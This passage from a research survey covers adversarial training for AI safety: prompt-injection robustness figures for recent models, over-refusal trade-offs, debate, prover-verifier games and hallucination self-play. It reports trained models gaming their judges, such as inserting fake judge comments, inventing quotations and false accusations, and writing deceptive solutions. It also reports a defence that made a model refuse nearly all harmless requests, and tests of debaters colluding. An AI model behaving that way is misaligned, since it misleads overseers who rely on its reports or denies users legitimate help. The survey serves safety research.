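| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 2.0% |

On Gray Swan's benchmark, Sol was hardly more robust than GPT-5.5, even though OpenAI's tests showed steady progress. The three GPT-5.6 models also rank in opposite orders on the two sets of tests. In OpenAI's they are close together and Luna does best, while in Gray Swan's Luna fails more than twice as often as Sol. Perhaps all three learned to resist GPT-Red's style of attack about equally well, and resistance to other attacks depends more on a model's general ability. Anthropic had an interest in publishing a comparison that its own model won, but that doesn't explain why Sol did hardly better than GPT-5.5.

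On Gray Swan's benchmark, a single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1 percent of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 20.0 percent of the time. If every attempt had the same independent chance, 15 attempts would succeed about 38 percent of the time. The gap suggests that Sol's failures are concentrated in certain scenarios, where a persistent attacker has a much better chance than average.

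A stricter test is to train a new attacker against the finished model. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) did this with Terra on AgentDyn, a set of tasks for AI agents. Training raised the share of cases in which the attacker succeeded within ten attempts from 6.1 percent to 45.0 percent. The researchers lacked the resources to repeat the training against Sol, so they tried the Terra attacker on Sol without further training. It succeeded within ten attempts in 7.3 percent of cases overall and in 16.7 percent of those that involved the code-sharing site GitHub. These figures don't show that Sol is secure, because the attacker's success rate against Terra was similar before training.

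In November 2026, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. They report that human red-teamers may be running out of successful attacks, especially on Gemini models, but that a more capable automated attacker could reliably mislead even models that had seemed robust on public benchmarks. The attacker tried to make models take random harmless actions, so they had to notice that the instruction came from the wrong source and couldn't rely on recognising a dangerous action. Such an attack is less serious than making an agent leak a password, and success rates for dangerous goals could be lower.

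Companies also protect their agents with safeguards outside the model. With such safeguards, Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 tests of browser agents, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Without them, Anthropic measured an attack success rate of 3.70 percent when the model reasoned at length before acting. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, describes a challenge in which 6,000 attempts failed to extract a secret from an email agent running Opus 4.6, an earlier model. Willison thinks the laboratories' training has made injections much harder, but he still advises against using an agent where one successful attack could do irreversible damage.

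### When refusing counts as a win

A model can lower its attack success rate by refusing more requests, including harmless ones. Liu and colleagues applied LLM-LAT, a rival to Self-RedTeam, to a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, and it stopped nearly all harmful answers. But the model also began refusing almost every harmless request on XSTest, a set of questions that only sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a process on a Linux computer. The share it answered fell from 92.4 to 0.4 percent. Self-RedTeam also made the model safer, but kept that share at about 95 percent.

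The loss of helpfulness can vary between models and between tests. After AdvGame training, a Llama model answered 69.9 percent of WildJailbreak's harmless requests, down from 98.8 percent. On XSTest the same model improved slightly, from 84.4 to 88.0 percent, so a developer who used only XSTest would have missed the drop.

Measurements by different teams are also hard to compare. Paulus and colleagues and Bullwinkel and colleagues both started from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

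| Defender | Team that measured it | HarmBench attacks that succeeded | WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded | Harmless WildJailbreak requests answered | XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | Paulus | 31.6% | 69.6% | 100.0% | 82.4% |
| Self-RedTeam | Paulus | 16.8% | 41.1% | 98.4% | 82.8% |
| AdvGame | Paulus | 4.7% | 8.5% | 94.4% | 81.2% |
| Original model | Bullwinkel | 18.8% | 85.9% | 99.2% | 95.6% |
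| Microsoft's method, 7-billion-parameter attacker | Bullwinkel | 8.1% | 31.7% | 95.6% | 95.6% |
| Microsoft's method, 14-billion-parameter attacker | Bullwinkel | 4.7% | 21.2% | 88.8% | 93.6% |

Bullwinkel and colleagues report that their defenders answer more XSTest requests than AdvGame's. But they took AdvGame's score from the earlier paper, and they measured the untrained model's score as 13 points higher than that paper did. Compared with the untrained model's score in the same paper, AdvGame lost 1.2 points, and their two defenders lost 0 and 2.0 points, so the methods perform about equally well on this test. The table also shows that, within one method, the larger attacker produced a safer defender, but one that refused more of WildJailbreak's harmless requests.

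For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports that targeted tests for needless refusals found normal abilities unaffected, but its announcement gives no figures. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that Sol's safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, but acknowledges that they can also get in the way of harmless users, who may retry their request on a less capable model. Because these safeguards include separate systems that monitor the model, their effect on harmless users doesn't show how much the training on GPT-Red's attacks affected normal use.

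GPT-Red's rewards should discourage the simplest form of over-refusal, since a defender that abandons the task gets no reward. A subtler form is still possible, where an agent learns to ignore all instructions in files, including those the user wants it to follow, such as the steps for installing a program. In the *Climbing the Hill* tests, Sol completed between 73 and 78 percent of users' tasks while under attack. To measure how much its caution reduces task completion, a tester would also need its results on the same tasks without an attack, and on tasks where the instructions in the file are legitimate.

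## Debate and checking games for answers that a judge cannot verify

A program can check whether an attack has extracted a planted password, but not whether a literature review is sound or a research plan will work. People can't easily judge these either if they have less expertise than the system that wrote them. The external check is then a person or model weaker than the system it judges. If training only rewards answers that the judge accepts, the system can learn to write answers whose mistakes the judge won't notice. Several methods therefore add a second learner that is rewarded for pointing out the mistakes.

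### The rules of debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training two agents to argue in front of a human judge:

1. Both agents see a question, and each states an answer. They may give the same one.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. The judge reads the exchange and picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information.
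4. The game is zero-sum, so each agent trains to raise its own chance of winning.

After training, the system can simply answer questions without debating them.

The debate proposal depends on the hypothesis that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a lying agent will usually lose to an opponent that exposes the lie, so training favours honesty. Irving and colleagues treat the hypothesis as an empirical question whose answer may differ between settings. They compare debate with Go, where a novice can't judge a strong program's move but can let two copies of the program play on from it and count the score at the end.

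Debates can be short because they follow a single line of argument. In one example, Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Each agent chooses the point it considers decisive, so the judge doesn't have to compare beaches, prices and weather. Alice has to keep defending Alaska, because she loses if she switches to Hawaii.

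### A dispute that comes down to one number

Irving and colleagues also describe a debate about the number of primes below some limit. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven between 1 and 16, when there are only six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She has to split her total between the two halves of the range, and Bob says which half is wrong. They then repeat this for the half he picked.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count for each half | Half that Bob disputes |
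|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9 to 16 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 13 to 16 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15 to 16 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 |

The judge only has to check that Alice's counts add up at each stage and that 15 is not prime. For a range of a million numbers, 20 rounds of halving are enough. If Alice had truthfully said six, Bob could not have led her to a false statement.

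Computer scientists would model the judge as a program that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, it can answer only questions it can solve quickly. If one agent may show it a solution, it can also handle problems whose solutions are quick to check, such as sudoku. Each further round of objection and reply widens the range of problems it can judge. With optimal play and a polynomial number of turns, Irving and colleagues proved, debate can settle every problem in the class PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs an astronomical amount of time. Irving and colleagues offer this result only as an analogy, because they don't expect trained models to reach optimal play and human judges make mistakes that a program would not.

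### A judge who sees six pixels

Irving and colleagues tested debate with pictures of handwritten digits. They first trained a judge to identify a digit from six randomly chosen non-black pixels, and it was right 59.4 percent of the time. In the debate, two players see the whole picture. One names the true digit and the other names a false one. They then take turns revealing pixels until the judge has seen six. Neither can lie about a pixel, but the player defending the false digit can choose misleading ones. The judge then decides which of the two digits better fits those pixels.

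With six pixels, the honest player won on 88.9 percent of the pictures, even though Irving and colleagues counted a picture as a win only if the truth beat all nine possible lies. With four pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 48.2 to 85.2 percent. When the liar did not have to commit to one digit and won if the judge made any wrong guess, the honest player's win rate fell to 74.4 percent with six pixels and 59.7 percent with four.

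The players chose their pixels by tree search and were not trained, so the experiment doesn't show that learners would discover honest play. The honest player also had an advantage it would lack in a debate in words, where a debater can invent evidence.

### Models trained to debate

A project that Anthropic described in 2023 trained language models to debate but did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first clear improvement, using difficult multiple-choice questions about short stories. Two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model could read the story, and each defended one of two answers. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo fine-tuned on human verdicts, saw only the passages that the debaters quoted. Each debater's reward was the judge's confidence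 in the answer it defended.

Training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. As a control, Arnesen and colleagues trained *consultants*, which argue without an opponent for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. The judge did not become more accurate as the consultants became more persuasive. In the strongest control, the judge read two consultants' cases, one for each answer, and neither consultant saw the other's case. This closed most of the gap between debate and a single consultant, so much of debate's advantage may come from the judge hearing both sides rather than from rebuttals. The judge was a more capable model than the debaters and lacked only access to the story, so the experiment provides little evidence about judges that can't follow an argument.

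Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, came closer to that case. At Google DeepMind, they trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition mathematics, with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. The trained model played both Alice, who solved the problem, and Bob, who criticised the solution. The judge voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob received the rest. The control condition had no Bob, so the judge saw only Alice's solution. Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers only to measure the results, not for judging or training.

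| What set the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Program with the correct answers | 77.3% |

The judge itself solved 66.7 percent of these problems, and the trained model surpassed it in each case. The critic recovered about 45 percent of the gap between the first and last rows.

The larger difference appeared later in training. Without a critic, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy and the judge's fell. She had learned to insert fake comments from the judge or Bob, and by 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of her answers contained them. With a critic, both her accuracy and the judge's stayed stable. This stability matters because a developer without the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

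Part of the stability may instead come from the training setup. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate and used only half of each batch to train Alice to solve problems, so she had less opportunity to learn tricks in the same number of steps. They also cite a concurrent experiment on easier problems in which the solver's accuracy rose but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections.

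A second test used a judge that could not reason before answering and had to keep its response under 50 words. Its verdicts deteriorated fastest without a critic, more slowly with one, and slowest when Alice could also reply to the criticism. When Alice could reply, training with this judge reached nearly the same accuracy as training with the stronger judge and a critic.

### When a critic helps

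Two studies tested which parts of a debate are necessary, without the expense of training. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, simulated training in 2026 by generating 50 solutions to each problem and 50 criticisms of each solution, then favouring those that did best with the judge. On programming problems, favouring solutions that pleased the judge lowered accuracy unless a critic was included. Choosing the most effective criticisms gave no measurable further benefit. Allowing a reply helped with programming and visual puzzles, but not with formal proofs.

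This null result seems to conflict with preliminary experiments by Kenton and colleagues, in which a critic that did not learn alongside Alice gave no improvement over the judge alone. The results may differ because selecting among 50 solutions finds only tricks the model already uses, whereas reinforcement learning can produce new ones that a fixed critic misses, just as image generators adapted to a critic with a fixed view. Arcadia Alignment's main experiments also covered only 28 questions, and the group acknowledges that its method can't detect small effects.

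In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) prompted five pairs of models to debate programming and logic problems. In the control condition, the model that wrote the solution defended it without a critic. They scored the judge by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

| Debater | Judge | Task | Change with a critic (points) |
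|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |

The last two differences could be chance. In those pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right from wrong solutions, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's claims without checking them. In the other three, the critic was better and the judge checked. Further rounds after the first criticism added no measurable benefit. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), a post that the same researchers revised in June, instead attributes the difference between the pairs to a minimum level of ability in the judge. Five pairs are too few to tell which explanation is right, but either way debate can fail with the weakest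 judges, which need help most.

### Solutions that a small model can check

A *prover-verifier game* trains a model to write solutions that a weaker one can check. In Kirchner and colleagues' 2024 version, a large model, the prover, solves school mathematics problems, and a much smaller model, the verifier, estimates whether each solution is correct. A helpful prover earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and a deceptive prover for wrong solutions that do. The verifier then trains on both kinds of solution, with the known answers as labels, before the next round.

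Over these rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate, and people working under time pressure got better at checking its solutions. They got worse at checking the deceptive prover's solutions, so the game also produces a skilled deceiver. Elasky and colleagues add that the game optimises for reasoning that is easy to follow rather than for true conclusions. It also needs known answers, at least during training, so a developer would have to hope that clear writing carries over to problems nobody has solved.

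Later systems have used similar games mainly to produce a better checker.

### Checking each step of a solution

A *process reward model* scores every step of a solution instead of only the final answer. The step labels used to train it usually come from people, or from a program that assumes a solution with the right answer has no wrong steps. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) replaces the fixed collection of mistakes in such training data with a generator that learns to make new ones. The generator takes a correct step from a worked solution and tries to introduce an error that the reward model will miss.

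| Generator's step | Checker's verdict | Generator's reward | Checker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | 1 | −1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 1 |
| Still correct | Correct | −1 | 1 |
| Still correct | Wrong | −1 | −1 |

The penalty in the last two rows stops the generator from winning by changing nothing. To decide whether the new step is wrong, a program compares its wording, numbers and order of operations with the original solution. Both players are Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion parameters. Half of the checker's examples are correct steps, and the rest come from current and past generators. In a problem about dice, the generator at first miscounted the odd faces. Later it made a much subtler error, taking a plain average of probabilities that needed different weights.

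A larger model proposed up to five versions of each step, and Juneja and colleagues used the finished checker to choose among them. The following scores are averages over four larger models. The strongest earlier checker was ReST-MCTS, which learns from solutions found by tree search.

| Test | ReST-MCTS | Adversarially trained checker |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 89.3 | 88.5 |
| JEEBench | 64.6 | 67.7 |
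| OlympiadBench | 73.4 | 78.6 |
| AIME25 | 83.9 | 86.4 |
| AMC | 53.7 | 55.3 |

The average gain is 2.3 points, less than the 3.4 that Juneja and colleagues report in their summary. There was no gain on MATH500, which resembles the training problems. The gains came on less familiar problems, where a checker that had only learned a fixed set of mistakes would likely struggle.

The checker's scores also worked as a reward for further training. A 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model reached 58.6 percent on JEEBench when trained on those scores, compared with 48.2 percent when trained on final answers alone. But the checker often failed to catch solutions that applied a theorem where its conditions didn't hold, such as using the alternating series test on a series that doesn't alternate. Juneja and colleagues suspect that their generator rarely produced such errors, so the checker had little chance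 to learn to catch them.

### Detecting claims that a document does not support

*Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang et al., 2026) applies the same idea to language models that answer questions from documents. These models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they make claims that the document contradicts or doesn't contain. A generator writes hallucinated answers, and a detector has to tell them from faithful ones. The generator's reward follows Absolute Zero's rule. It is the share of the detector's ten attempts that miss the hallucination, or zero if all ten miss it.

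The generator can win most easily by writing a true answer, since the detector will correctly find nothing wrong with it. Yang and colleagues therefore reward the generator only if its answer omits the known correct answer to the question, or names people, places or other things that appear in neither the question nor the document. They also penalise trivial answers and refusals. Without the two conditions, the generator earned the full reward, but none of ten sampled answers was a hallucination. With all the safeguards, nine in ten answers were hallucinations.

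The detectors were scored on RAGTruth, a set of answers in which people marked the errors, using F1, which combines the share of hallucinations found with the share of alarms that are right. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 detector that reasons before answering scored 70.1 after reinforcement learning on human labels. Three rounds of self-play without those labels raised its score to 74.3, close to GPT-4o's 74.5. A version that answers without reasoning rose from 78.9 to 80.5 after one round.

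Scores on a second benchmark, LLM-AggreFact, show the value of a generator that keeps learning. They are averages over 11 tasks for a Qwen3 detector with 4 billion parameters.

| Generator | Before self-play | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps learning | 82.5 | 83.8 | 84.4 |
| Fixed | 82.5 | 83.3 | 73.6 |

The best specialised detector, FaithLens, scored 86.4, but it was trained on explanations from a much larger model. Yang and colleagues say their method needs no external supervision, though it uses known answers as a check on the generator, and the detector's training starts with human labels.

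### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In the debate about primes, Bob could always tell which half of the range contained the error. An *obfuscated argument* is a false argument whose flaw neither debater can find. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) credits Barnes with identifying the problem in 2020.

Suppose Alice multiplies two enormous primes and claims that the result has no divisors except 1 and itself. A fast test tells Bob that the number is not prime, so he knows the claim is false. Alice divides the possible divisors into ranges and asserts that none of the ranges contains one. One of these assertions is wrong, but Bob can't say which without factoring the number, and no published method can do that in a practical time for numbers of this size. If he has to dispute one range out of 100, he will probably pick one where Alice is right, and lose. (Alice knows the factors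 here, but she could make the same argument about a number someone else had constructed.)

A judge could also run the fast test, but no such test exists for a long argument about economics or engineering. The judge also cannot reject every argument whose critic claims it contains an error somewhere, because a dishonest critic could say that about a sound argument. The hypothesis behind debate fails when a false argument is easier to construct than to refute.

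### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a different game in 2025. As Guan and Hou describe it, the *prover* breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the *estimator* gives each a probability of being true. The prover then picks the claim whose probability seems most wrong, and they repeat the process on that claim until they reach one simple enough for the judge to check. The prover gains by showing that the estimator's probabilities were wrong, and the estimator gains by making them accurate.

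The estimator no longer has to find the flaw in an argument to doubt its conclusion. Suppose an argument needs 100 independent steps and the estimator gives each a 99 percent chance of being true. The chance that all are true is then 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. To win, a dishonest prover would have to find steps whose probabilities are clearly too low, but nearly all the steps are true and the estimator has already rated each at 99 percent.

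An honest prover with a sound 100-step argument has a similar difficulty. If the estimator raised the probability of each step from 99 to 99.9 percent, the chance that the whole argument holds would rise from 37 to 90 percent, even though no single estimate was far off. The guarantee therefore covers only *stable* arguments, in which small changes to the probabilities of the steps don't greatly change the conclusion. It also assumes that the estimator plays its best response and that a true claim can be broken down into claims the judge can check in a manageable number of stages. It is uncertain how many important true claims have such arguments.

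Guan and Hou tried to train two copies of a Llama 3.2 model to play this game, using questions about long passages. Larger language models checked the final claims. The training failed, with the players either exploiting weaknesses in the estimator or settling into uninformative play. Guan and Hou conclude that training may be unable to reach a good equilibrium even if one exists in theory, and argue that model size is not the only cause of the failure. The experiment is too small to establish this. Each model had only 1 billion parameters, and before training the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability. The prover was updated at most 20 times, once every five rounds for up to 100 rounds.

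### Judges that can be persuaded

These games all depend on what convinces the judge, except those with known answers. Irving and colleagues worried that people might reject a sound argument because it contradicts what they already believe. Carro, Mester and colleagues tested this in experiments with 507 people in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated questions about ten unfamiliar topics in science and technology, and about half the judges started with a false belief about the topic. The experiments used prompts and did not train the models.

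Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. When a single consultant argued for one answer, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a difference that could be chance. The accuracy of a weighted vote among several people who had read the debate rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. The gains from debate are real, but guessing between two answers would be right half the time, so a reward based on one person's verdict would still be wrong very often.

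Language models benefited less consistently. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, but the drop was not statistically significant. Carro and colleagues also had panels of AI judges discuss their answers. When the judges were copies of one model, a correct minority switched to the majority's answer more often than an incorrect minority did. The opposite happened in panels of different models, which suggests that copies are vulnerable to the same false arguments.

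Training pushes debaters to find such weaknesses in the judge. When Kenton and colleagues set no limit on the length of criticisms, Bob's became much longer and he won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long text. A limit of 50 to 150 words stopped this, but it also left him less room to explain a subtle error. Bob was also told to confirm correct solutions, but this made no difference by the end of training, because he was rewarded for persuading the judge that Alice was wrong. With the weakened judge, he invented quotations from her solution and falsely accused her of misreading the question. Kenton and colleagues expect debaters to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them.

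In another test, a critic received the correct answers during training. It learned to recognise wrong solutions fairly well, but made only slow progress when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth. So even a critic that can identify an error may be unable to convince the judge of it.

### Players that might cooperate

Debate also fails if the two players work together, for example by agreeing on a false answer and leaving out every serious objection. This is a natural concern when one model plays both sides, as in the Gemini experiment. The zero-sum reward discourages this in any single debate, because a player that keeps quiet about an error gives up a win. But training may never teach a player to point out the error if both copies share a blind spot, as KataGo's copies did with rings of stones.

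Evidence on deliberate collusion is scarce. In the closest test, Kenton and colleagues told Alice to give a wrong answer and Bob to steer the weakened judge to the wrong verdict. Early in training, Alice complied, and Bob often overlooked obvious errors or conceded to faulty mathematics. The rewards then overrode Alice's instructions, and Alice went back to solving problems correctly, with about the same peak accuracy as without the misleading instructions.

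Bob did not recover in the same way. He kept inventing errors in Alice's arithmetic, the judge kept believing him, and its verdicts stayed worse than in ordinary debates. The players were also following an instruction that training could easily replace. A much harder test would use two models that had learned to cooperate on their own and gained something from it beyond the reward for winning.
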